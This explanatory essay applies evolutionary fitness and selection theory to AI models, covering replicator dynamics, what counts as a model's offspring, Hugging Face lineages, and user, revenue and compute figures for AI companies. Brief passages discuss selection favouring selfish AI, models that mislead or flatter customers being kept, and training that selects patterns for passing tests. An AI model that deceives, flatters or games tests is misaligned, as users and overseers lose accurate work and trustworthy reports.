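# Developers and Users as the Selectors of AI Models: What Plays the Role of Fitness

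## Selection, fitness and the life of an AI model

Selection occurs when some variants in a population leave more descendants than others, making their traits more common. In natural selection, environmental factors such as cold, predators, disease and rivals determine which variants leave more descendants. In artificial selection, people decide which plants or animals reproduce. Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works toward a planned result, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like and change the breed without intending to.

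An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it acquires during training. Companies copy models, alter them, give them computing power and withdraw them, while users and paying customers choose among those on offer. Models do not normally copy themselves. Biologists use "fitness" to mean what makes one variant spread at the expense of another. For AI models, what plays that role depends on the selector, meaning whoever or whatever decides which variants to copy, keep or end.

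### Three conditions for evolution

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while these principles hold.

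Variation is easy to find among both animals and AI models. Puppies from one litter differ in size, coat and boldness, and two models that a company trains on slightly different data differ in how well they write code, how long their answers are and which requests they refuse.

A hare that keeps its white winter coat after the snow has melted is less fit than one that turned brown in time, because foxes spot it more easily and it leaves fewer young on average. Similarly, a company may try two AI models on test users, then run one on thousands of machines and build its next product from it, and delete the other. Variants can differ in fitness without competing for scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, but if one divides faster, its share still rises. If the strains divide every 20 and 30 minutes, say, a single cell of each becomes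 32,768 and 1,024 cells, respectively, after five hours.

A variant's fitness also depends on its environment. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed chemical building blocks with a copying enzyme and let the mixture multiply strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. When they added a substance that hinders copying, the ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The RNA depended on copying machinery that the experimenters supplied, much as a model depends on its developer's machines, but Lewontin still counted the result as natural selection. One difference is that the enzyme's copying speed depended on chemistry, while a company can decide to stop copying a model because it dislikes it.

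Heredity is the condition that needs the most care. Calves of cows that give a lot of milk tend to give a lot of milk themselves. Similarly, a fine-tuned model, meaning one that somebody has trained a little further for a special purpose, starts from its parent's weights and keeps most of the parent's abilities and faults. Lewontin required only a correlation between parent and offspring, so cultural inheritance would count as well as genetic. In 1970 he required offspring to inherit fitness itself, but his 1985 version, quoted in the philosophy of biology chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires only that they resemble their parents in their traits. A successor to a popular AI model can inherit its tone and skills and still fail, because by then customers compare it with stronger rivals. That would satisfy the 1985 condition but could violate the 1970 one.

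*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues from conditions like these that competition will favour selfish AI. The conditions alone imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones.

Lewontin's principles of natural selection leave open which population is evolving. He applied them to any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, from molecules to communities of species, and noted that selection at one level can oppose selection at another. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle called red increases relative to the normal particle inside the cell, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies. AI has at least two such levels, the models and the companies that make them, and a company can sometimes grow by discontinuing a model that its customers liked.

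### Expected and realised fitness

The fitness of a variant is how much it tends to contribute to later generations of its population, and its realised fitness is how much it does contribute. If fitness were the number of offspring an organism left, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, which is an old complaint against Darwin's theory. Philosophers usually reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains, that fitness is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. An organism can have a strong disposition to leave offspring and, through bad luck, leave none.

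A new type can die out by chance even when it is fitter than the rest of its population. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, define absolute fitness, *W*, as the expected number of surviving offspring an individual leaves over one full life cycle. Relative fitness compares a type with the rest of its population. They also describe a result of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. In a population of constant size, where other individuals leave one surviving offspring on average, a mutant that leaves an average of 1 + *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of escaping early extinction, provided *s* is small. A mutant type with a 5 per cent advantage therefore dies out early about nine times in ten.

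Averages can also mislead. In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, each organism in one line leaves 2 offspring every year, while each in another leaves 1 in odd years and 3 in even years, so both lines average 2. If parents die after breeding, one organism in the steady line has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants after ten years, while one in the erratic line has 3⁵ = 243. The Encyclopedia gives 512 for the steady line, which is the count after nine years. Because growth multiplies, one poor generation reduces the size of every later generation, and one disastrous release may have a similar effect on a family of AI models.

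It is hard to infer an AI model's expected fitness from how widely it spreads. Accidents unrelated to its quality can help or hurt it, such as a phone maker installing it by default or its developer running out of money the month it comes out. Biologists can average out such accidents across many carriers of the same gene. But a company launches a given model only once, so any estimate of its expected fitness has to come from comparing it with other models that differed in many ways.

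### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations in which the success of a behaviour depends on how common the other behaviours are. Its standard tool, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed in 1978, is the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

The subscript *i* labels one type in the population. *x_i* is that type's share of the population, a number between 0 and 1, and *t* is time, so *dx_i/dt* is the rate at which the share changes. *f_i* is the fitness of type *i*, and *f̄* is the population's average fitness, the sum of each type's fitness multiplied by its share. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below, and a share of zero stays at zero.

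The equation follows from ordinary growth. If the number of individuals of each type grows at its own rate *f_i*, dividing each number by the total gives the types' shares. This division brings in the average growth rate, as the derivation in *Towards a replicator dynamics model of age structured populations* shows. Suppose model A accounts for 10 per cent of all running copies of AI models and grows at a rate of 0.5 a month, while model B accounts for the other 90 per cent and grows at 0.3. The average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32. A's share then rises at 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.32) = 0.018 a month, or 1.8 percentage points, and B's share falls at the same speed, although the number of copies of B grows every month.

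If *a_ij* is the payoff type *i* gets from an encounter with type *j*, then *f_i* is the average payoff of *i* against a randomly chosen opponent, or the sum of *a_ij x_j* over all types *j*. A payoff may be food, territory or money, but the equation describes growth, so evolutionary game theory assumes that payoff sets the rate of reproduction. In the textbook game of Hawk and Dove, two animals contest a resource of value *V*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) makes explicit that, in the biological reading, *V* is the winner's gain in Darwinian fitness, so it already includes the conversion of food into offspring.

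Strictly, *f_i* is a growth rate, not a number of offspring. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) defines it as the logarithm of the factor by which a type multiplies, so payoffs can be negative even though a number of offspring cannot. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a type with a birth rate of 0.2 and a death rate of 0.1 leaves two offspring per lifetime and grows at a rate of 0.1. If both rates double, it still leaves two offspring per lifetime but grows at 0.2.

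The conversion comes with other assumptions. In *Density games*, a variable death rate holds the total population constant. Encounters happen at random in a very large population. The derivation in *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) assumes that strategies become more or less common only through reproduction, so no individual changes strategy during its life and no new strategy arrives from outside.

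Companies and customers constantly violate that hypothesis, since a customer can switch models in an afternoon. The replicator equation can still hold, but only if people switch in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites a proof by Karl Schlag that the population follows the equation, without any reproduction, if each player looks at one other player chosen at random and copies that player's strategy with a probability proportional to how much better it did. Customers who pick up whatever seems to work for their neighbours might come close to this. Customers who study every product on the market follow a different rule, and different rules produce different equations. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm showed that under two of these other equations, a strategy that is worse than another in every circumstance can persist.

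When people rather than genes carry the strategies, theorists usually let *f* stand for something everybody wants more of, such as money. But the money an AI model earns goes to its developer, and it leads to more copies or descendants of that model only if the developer chooses to spend it that way. The assumption that payoff stands for offspring leaves out this choice.

### From training to retirement

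A model's life begins with training. The developer, the company or laboratory that builds the model, chooses its size, gathers text, images and computer code, and runs an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until it predicts this material well. Further training rewards answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. The developer's staff decide what to reward and when to stop, but the algorithm sets the individual weights, which nobody could write by hand.

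A single training effort produces many versions of a model, some saved at different points and others given different later rounds of training. Developers choose among them by comparing scores on standard tests, probing for dangerous or embarrassing behaviour, and sometimes showing rival versions to a small share of users. Most versions are dropped and people outside the company rarely hear of them, so much of the selection happens before paying customers can influence it.

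At release, the developer makes the chosen version available through an app, through a paid API that lets customers' software send requests to the model, or by publishing the weights. The developer also sets the price and decides who may use the model and for what.

An operator runs a model by loading its weights onto chips. Each running copy is called an instance, and operators add or remove instances as demand changes. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call easy duplication a fundamental fact about AI software and note that it lets a developer spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances. Instances of one version have the same weights, so selection among them has no inherited differences to act on. It is unclear whether starting a thousand new instances counts as reproduction. Smith and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in yeast,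 where a cell division is a birth if one counts cells and growth if one counts colonies.

Fine-tuning brings variation back. The developer or a customer trains the released model further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or a company's own code, producing new weights close to the old ones. Meanwhile, the developer works on a successor, which may start from the old model's weights, or may start from scratch but reuse its data and methods and train on some of its answers.

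Once the successor is ready, keeping the old model running takes up chips and staff time that could go elsewhere. Deprecation is the developer's announcement that it will withdraw a model, normally with a date and a suggested replacement, so that customers can move their software. Retirement is the withdrawal itself, when the developer stops serving the model. The developer may keep the weights in storage, so retirement does not necessarily destroy the model.

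How much of this the developer controls depends on who holds the weights. With closed weights, the developer keeps the file and sells only access. Customers may be able to fine-tune the model, but only on machines the developer runs or authorises, and unless the weights are stolen, the developer can shut down every copy at once. With open weights, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run, alter and share it within the terms of the licence. Open weights are not the same as open source, because the training data and code often stay private. The developer of an open model can stop maintaining it and recommend a newer one, but cannot recall the copies, and other people's fine-tuned versions may stay in use for years afterwards.

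A farmer who owns the herd, chooses the bull and counts the calves can work out realised fitness from the farm's records. For an AI model, different people make the decisions. Researchers choose which version to release, managers allocate the chips, and customers' requests determine how many instances are worth running. If the weights are open, people the developer has never met decide whether the model has any descendants. What, then, is the model's fitness, and who decides it?

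## What counts as the offspring of an AI model

Fitness is measured by counting descendants, so anyone comparing the fitness of two AI models must first decide what counts as a descendant. This is rarely a problem with cattle, because a calf is a separate animal born to a particular cow. Researchers who apply evolutionary ideas to AI have variously counted instances, sets of weights, lineages, and designs or training recipes, so the same model can have a million offspring by one count and none by another.

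### Four candidate units

Instances are the easiest offspring to count. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats instances as the individuals in a mathematical model of AI populations. It defines an instance as the computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model, so one copy of a larger model counts as several instances. An instance's offspring are the instances it contributes to the next cycle of training and deployment, for example because its revenue paid for them. The paper assumes a cycle lasts three months to a year.

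The number of instances measures how common a type of model is, but making more instances does not create new types. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which small language models reproduced with heritable variation, and notes that a lineage that copies itself perfectly no longer evolves.

Population growth also depends on whether instances act separately. Suppose half the copies of a model do coding work and half do tutoring. In half of all cycles, each coding copy leaves 3 offspring and each tutoring copy 0.5, and in the other half the figures swap. The population multiplies by 1.75 every cycle, or about 269 times over ten cycles. If all the copies did the same work in each cycle, the population would multiply by 3 or 0.5, and five cycles of each would leave it only about 7.6 times larger. Lo and Zhao assume that instances act independently, and call this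 an approximation when several instances together run one large model.

A model's offspring are modified copies of its weights. People make them by fine-tuning the weights, merging them with another model's, or quantizing them, which means storing the numbers less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) propose that regulators treat model variants as genetic material. On this view, a model dies only when nobody has a copy of its weights, so a retired model in storage resembles a seed in a seed bank.

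A model can descend from another through data or design as well as weights. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection. It compares training to the development of an embryo, and counts fine-tuning, next-generation training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as reproduction.

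A design or recipe can spread without any model changing hands, because another team can read a paper and repeat the method.

| Unit | Copying | What the copy inherits | Who decides | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Loading the same weights onto more chips | Everything in the weights | The operator, following demand | The operator switches it off |
| Weights | Fine-tuning, merging or quantizing the file | Most abilities and faults | Whoever holds the file | Nobody has the file any more |
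| Lineage | Building a model from an older one's weights, data or design | Whatever the builders reuse | The developer, and outsiders if the weights are open | Nobody builds on any member |
| Design or recipe | Repeating a method from a paper or from code | The method, without the first model's learned skills | Any researcher who knows of it | Teams stop using it, though an old paper can revive it |

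### Hard cases

A fine-tune of an open model is the clearest case of descent because it starts from its parent's weights. The parent's developer may never know the fine-tune exists.

Distillation is harder to classify because the small model learns to answer like the larger one but receives none of its weights and may have a different design. It descends from the larger model by lineage but not by weights. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares the inheritance of learned improvements with Lamarckian evolution, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Puppies don't inherit a skill their mother learned, such as opening a gate, but a model can pass on a skill it learned in fine-tuning to the next model.

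A retired model's answers may also remain on web pages and in code, which developers collect to train later models. Human writing reaches models in the same way, though few people would call a model the offspring of a newspaper. Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents suggests counting a later model as a descendant if it resembles the retired one more than it resembles other models of that period, for instance by repeating its odd phrases or mistakes. Usually the retired model's influence will be too faint to detect, and then it makes little sense to count it.

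A successor that the same team trains from scratch has none of the old model's weights, but it may share its data, its code and the judgement of the people who built it. Judged by weights alone, it is not the old model's offspring. The company will probably give it the old name with a higher number, though, and *Task Ecologies* would also call it offspring. Both definitions can be useful. Someone checking whether a hidden fault has passed to the new model would look at the weights and data, while someone studying which training methods are spreading would look at the training recipe.

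### An example with two models

Suppose model A runs as a million instances, and its developer retires it without building anything on it. Model B runs as ten thousand instances, but its weights are open and other people have made 500 fine-tuned models from it.

If we count instances as offspring, A had a hundred times as many as B while both were running. Lo and Zhao's count raises this to 800 times if each copy of A needs eight times as much computing power as a copy of B. If we count by weights instead, B has 500 offspring and A has none.

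The comparison by lineage depends on how much people use the fine-tuned models. If each runs as 20 copies, B's family has 10,000 + 500 × 20 = 20,000 instances, and A's family still has 50 times as many. The families are the same size if the fine-tuned models average 1,980 copies each. The comparison also depends on when instances are counted, because A's family has no running instances once the developer switches A off.

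If three rival companies have adopted A's training method and nobody has adopted B's, A is fitter when we count copies of the design, even though the rivals' models contain none of A's weights. So A is fitter by instances, B is fitter by weights, and the other two counts depend on facts that may be unknown to both developers.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing AI models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models there and linked each derived model to the parent its developer had named. The most downloaded model in their data was a detector of explicit images, while the one with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, from Black Forest Labs. As in the example of A and B, the top model by downloads was not the top model by number of children.

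One family begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. The original has 18 children, of which 13 are quantized versions and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children. Some families on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, the short structured descriptions that list things like a model's task, licence and languages. They scored the overlap between two descriptions from 0 to 1, giving more weight to terms that are rare elsewhere. Models from the same family were considerably more alike than models picked at random. But siblings were more alike than parent and child, so the fine-tuned models seem to be changing in the same direction. If each child copied its parent with random errors, two siblings would differ by the errors of both and be less alike than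 either is to its parent.

Laufer and colleagues defined the mutation rate as the fraction of all the traits listed by a parent or its child that the two do not share. If a parent lists English, French and German and its child lists only English, the rate is two thirds. A model has only one licence, so the rate for licences is how often the child's differs from the parent's. It differed in 14.98 per cent of 320,065 inheritances, and the task differed in 23 per cent. Licences tended to move from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms. Languages narrowed toward English, and a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

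Developers or their software write the metadata that Laufer and colleagues call the model's DNA. A developer can change the licence without changing the weights, or retrain the weights heavily without updating the description. About 30 per cent of derived models have documentation with wording such as "automatically generated", so some of the likeness between siblings may come from people using the same fine-tuning tools. The study also covers only the links that developers recorded. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 count as separate families because the site lists each as a base model. The main comparisons include only fine-tunes and leave out merged models, which have two or more parents.

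### Fitness effects in model designs

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, studied the components of designs instead of whole models. He compiled 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component of a model, keep everything else the same and measure its performance again. Spiro defines the fitness effect as

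$$\Delta = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{|\text{score before}|}$$

so a model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent gets −0.05. Among 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68 per cent of the removals were harmful, 19 per cent were neutral and 13 per cent were beneficial. The proportion of harmful changes is close to that in some viruses. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, only 1 to 6 per cent of mutations were beneficial, and he attributes the difference to researchers trying changes that they expect to help.

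That explanation is doubtful for removals, since researchers often take a component out to show that the model needs it. The 140 experiments that Spiro collected by hand included no beneficial changes. Of the other 795, which a language model extracted from papers, 15.3 per cent showed beneficial changes. Spiro argues that the hand-picked set was too narrow, but extraction errors could also produce the gap. The biological data are also weaker than they look, because he had data on individual mutations for only two organisms and reconstructed the rest from published summaries. He concedes that published experiments may overrepresent successful designs, and that machines made of many parts might show a similar pattern without evolving.

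The larger difficulty is that a test score does not measure how many offspring a model has. A component that improves accuracy slightly but doubles the cost of running the model has a positive effect on Spiro's measure, yet other teams may never copy it. His data show how sensitive finished designs are to changes, but not which designs go on to have descendants.

### Borrowing between companies

Spiro also counted 14 design features that different research groups had invented at least three times. One was attention, a mechanism that lets a model weigh each part of its input against the others. In his main count, it had five independent origins, or four when he required different fields and no shared authors. But researchers read one another's papers, so some of these groups may have borrowed the idea, and Spiro calls his counts upper bounds.

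The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, distinguish vertical transmission, from parent to offspring, from horizontal transmission, between members of the same generation. If transmission is only vertical and each offspring has one parent, descent forms a branching tree. When one company adopts another's method, it connects two branches, and after enough borrowing it is no longer clear which branch a model belongs to. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model using a rival's training method and answers from a third company's model. The result has three sources, and there is no rule for how much of it descends from each. Biologists have such a rule for animals that reproduce sexually, because each parent supplies about half the genes.

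Borrowing also allows a method to spread while its inventor's lineage shrinks. If company X invents a cheaper way to train models and company Y uses it to take X's customers, someone who counts X's models would wrongly conclude that the method failed.

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages tangle in this way. That is true of whole lineages. But bacteria also pass genes to unrelated neighbours, and biologists deal with this by following the gene. A researcher could similarly follow a training technique from company to company. Counting its uses would show how well the technique is spreading, but not whether any particular model is likely to have successors.

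### Drexler's objection

The engineer Eric Drexler rejects the comparison between AI models and organisms. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (weights), architectures, training procedures and choices of data, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". An organism that dies before breeding leaves no descendants, so every surviving lineage consists of ancestors that lived long enough to breed. Training, in contrast, adjusts the weights step by step, and even a poor intermediate version passes information to the next one. Developers also share methods through papers and code. They judge a model by how well it does its tasks, and this measure does not reward the model for continuing to exist.

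Drexler adds that a single AI product may combine dozens of models that start up for one job and then stop, which leaves no lasting individual for selection to favour. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry applies the argument to deception. A moth whose wings fool predators leaves more young, but he says a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

Developers do choose among whole systems, however. Nobody can test a training procedure without training a model with it, and at release a company picks one finished model over others. Biologists make a similar distinction between what is passed on and what is tested. Boudry and Friederich recall Richard Dawkins's point that organisms are too short-lived to persist as copies, whereas genes can last for many generations. Selection still depends on how whole organisms fare. Drexler's list can likewise be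 read as an account of what AI models pass on, while people test the finished model. He says that AI development resembles animal breeding more than evolution in the wild, and breeders choose whole animals.

Boudry's claim is right about a single conversation but less secure for a version over its whole life. A developer may withdraw a model that loses customers by misleading them and build the successor from a different one, or may keep a model's flattery because customers like it and stay. In the behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the unit of selection is smaller. It is a cognitive pattern, which counts as selected when it has influence through deployment. If training rewards a coding model for passing tests, a pattern that helps it pass them can be selected in this sense even if the model as a whole has no stake in survival.

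The objection still holds in that a model's own survival is only weakly linked to the spread of its traits. A wolf that dies before breeding has no pups, but a developer can delete a model after a week and still reuse its data, design and answers in later models. The link is stronger for weights, because nobody can fine-tune a file that no longer exists. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest when the recipe is the unit of selection and weakest when the weights are.

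### What is left of the replicator equation

The replicator equation follows from ordinary growth, so it holds for instances, weights or lineages as long as one counts the same unit throughout and the growth rates include every gain and loss. Using it to make predictions requires further assumptions, which depend on the unit.

Instances satisfy two of the replicator equation's assumptions well. There can be thousands or millions of instances, so chance matters less, and each copy is the same type as its original. But customers and operators decide which instance handles which job, so encounters are far from random. The equation also implies that a type with a share of zero stays at zero, but a developer that has kept a retired model's weights can bring it back.

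For weights, the assumption that offspring are the same type as their parents fails, because fine-tuning changes the type. Theorists add mutation to the equation to allow for this:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j x_j f_j Q_{ji} - x_i \bar f$$

Here *Q_ji* is the probability that a child of type *j* belongs to type *i*, and the other symbols are as before. Suppose half of all models are multilingual and half English-only, and both types reproduce at a rate of 1 a year. If 30 per cent of the multilingual models' children are English-only and the reverse never happens, the English-only share initially rises at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, a year, even though neither type is fitter. The drift toward English on Hugging Face therefore does not show that English-only models have more descendants, since developers may be turning multilingual models into English-only ones.

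The most advanced models have few lineages, so one bad launch or one lucky contract can outweigh a real difference in fitness. Developers also borrow from one another's lineages, and new lineages enter from outside the population. The equation can hold for recipes if research teams imitate one another in the way Schlag's proof requires.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* sets out conditions under which lineages would follow a version of the equation with mutation. The conditions are that models' traits stay fixed during use, a model's fitness does not depend on which other models exist, people choose parent models in proportion to fitness, offspring resemble their parents apart from mutations, and the next generation depends only on the present one. According to the paper, borrowing is a fairly harmless departure from these conditions,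 because it can speed up the search for better models without changing what counts as better. Rapid changes in the tasks people want done are more serious, as are rivals whose presence reverses the ranking of two models. The conditions are described as more plausible for controlled populations of very small models than for the commercial market.

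## Adoption, revenue and compute as measures of fitness

Outsiders can rarely count a commercial model's descendants, because companies do not publish how many instances they run or how much of one model they reuse in its successor. Companies do publish or leak their user numbers, their revenue and how much computing power they buy. People use these figures to judge which AI is winning, but different figures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

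### What each figure counts

Adoption is how much people use a model. Weekly active users are the accounts that use a product at least once in a week, so a person who asks for one recipe counts as much as a programmer who uses it every day. Tokens served are the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes for its users. If the recipe takes 1,000 tokens and the programmer's week takes 10 million, the programmer counts 10,000 times as much by this measure. Downloads count how often people fetch an open model's weights, whether or not they run them.

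Users decide whether to open an app, but the developer usually decides which model answers them. When OpenAI puts a new model in ChatGPT, the model starts with users its predecessors attracted. Extra use leads to extra instances only if somebody pays for the chips. Extra use can also help the developer build a successor, because conversations are useful training material.

Revenue is what customers pay over a stated period, before the company subtracts its costs. The developer sets the price, customers decide how much to buy, and the developer decides whether the money pays for more instances, a successor or a different model. AI companies often quote a run rate, also called annualised revenue. A run rate typically takes the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day and extends it over twelve months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s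 disappointing debut*). A company that earned $2 billion last month can claim a run rate of $24 billion, even if it earned only $10 billion in the past year.

Compute share is the fraction of a stated stock of computing power that goes to one model. The stock may be one company's chips or all the AI chips in the world, and analysts measure the stock in dollars, watts or equivalents of a standard chip. A company's managers decide how to divide its compute. Compute share is the measure closest to a count of instances, since Lo and Zhao define an instance by the computing power it needs. But a model's share can also rise because the model is inefficient. Compute used for research and training serves no customers but produces the next model.

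### An invented example

Suppose a company runs model A behind a free chat assistant with a paid tier, and sells model B to businesses. Over six months both models gain users and revenue. Meanwhile, managers move ten percentage points of the company's compute from A to B and keep the remaining 30 per cent for research.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (millions) | 100 → 120 | 10 → 10.5 | 90.9% → 92.0% |
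| Monthly revenue ($ millions) | 100 → 102 | 200 → 260 | 33.3% → 28.2% |
| Share of company compute | 40% → 30% | 30% → 40% | 57.1% → 42.9% |

A's users grew by 20 per cent while the two models' combined users grew by 18.6 per cent, so A's share of users rose. A's revenue grew by 2 per cent while combined revenue grew by 20.7 per cent, so its share of revenue fell. The replicator equation holds for both measures, but the winner differs because users and revenue grew at different rates.

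Monthly revenue per user fell from $1 to 85 cents for A and rose from $20 to $24.76 for B. At the start, a percentage point of the company's compute earned $2.5 million a month if it went to A and $6.7 million if it went to B, so managers who wanted revenue had a reason to move compute to B.

Model A served 20 per cent more users with a smaller share of the compute. It may have become more efficient, or the company may have let its answers get slower or shorter. The company may also have bought more chips. If its total compute doubled from 1,000 units to 2,000, A's compute rose from 400 units to 600 while its share fell from 40 to 30 per cent.

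The company could still favour A in the long run. If it plans to sell advertising, A's 120 million users may be worth more in two years than B's revenue is now, and the company could spend all the research compute on a successor to A. B would then have no descendants, even though it had more revenue and more instances than A.

### Users and revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Something similar separates OpenAI from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. OpenAI has far more users and Anthropic has more revenue.

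| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Users or customers, late 2026 | Over 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT (company's own count, unaudited) | About 40 million customers (from its share-sale filing) |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion (leaked, unaudited) | About $17 billion (filed interim figure) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion (leaked, unaudited) | $567 million (filed interim figure) |

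Anthropic disclosed its figures to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sold shares to the public in November. Interim accounts in such filings are usually unaudited, but the company is legally responsible for errors in them.

ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion a year later, according to company counts listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled over roughly the same year, a person familiar with the figures told Bloomberg, whose report The Straits Times published as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Even within one company, revenue grew much faster than the number of users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts paying customers at about 8.5 per cent of weekly users.

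Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from a small share of its customers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, counts more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they spent $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. On average, a large customer spent about $2.2 million and a small one $230, so one large customer brought in as much as 9,500 small ones. The large customers make up 0.03 per cent of all customers, so they would barely show up in a count of users.

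The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of Microsoft's sales, roughly 20 cents on the dollar, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. This difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead but probably does not create it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar in the first half of 2026 after paying for serving customers, partner fees and marketing. If the same proportion held in the third quarter, that amount would be $11.2 billion, still more than OpenAI's $10 billion.

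Run rates are less reliable. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. But OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said that the company ended September with close to $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI projected $70 billion for the end of the year. The September story may have mistaken this projection for the current figure or used a broader definition.

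The $50 billion run rate can be consistent with sales of $10 billion a quarter, or $40 billion a year, because sales were growing during the quarter. They averaged $3.3 billion a month, while a $50 billion run rate implies about $4.2 billion in the last month.

Revenue can also come from people who are building a competitor. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its terms of service supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue, or roughly $2 billion of the $33 billion it earned in nine months. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says that these customers probably include other AI laboratories that train models on Claude's answers. If so, the same payments count towards Claude's revenue and pay for distilling Claude into rival models. Those models are descendants of Claude, but Anthropic is unlikely to count them as a success.

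Free users may become worth more to OpenAI, which introduced advertising in ChatGPT in 2026 and says the ads already bring in $3 billion a year at the current rate. That is less than $3 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who do not pay.

Usage shares by model are harder to find than company totals. Forlini cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. The data showed Google's Neon model gaining share after its release in late November 2026. They cover only requests sent through OpenRouter, which leaves out most people who use ChatGPT or buy Claude directly, so a model can lead there and still have a small share of the whole market.

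### Where the compute goes

AI companies use much of their compute to develop new models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on inference, which means running trained models, and $5 billion on compute for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion, or about $480 million. The proportion was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other work that customers never see. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation could differ because research may use chips less efficiently than a large training run.

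Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's filing that serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 per cent a year earlier. As a measure of fitness, this share would suggest that Claude was in decline, but over the same period revenue grew fourteenfold and spending on serving customers rose 2.3 times. The share fell because spending on everything else rose faster. At least 66 per cent of the 2026 bill went to training, research and internal use. Internal use includes copies of Claude that work for Anthropic's own staff, so this figure does not separate spending on the present generation from spending on the next.

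Anthropic also wrote in the filing that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had. If so, adoption partly measures how many chips the company owns. If customers ask for 150 units of work and the company can supply only 100, usage is 100, and it would stay at 100 if demand fell to 110.

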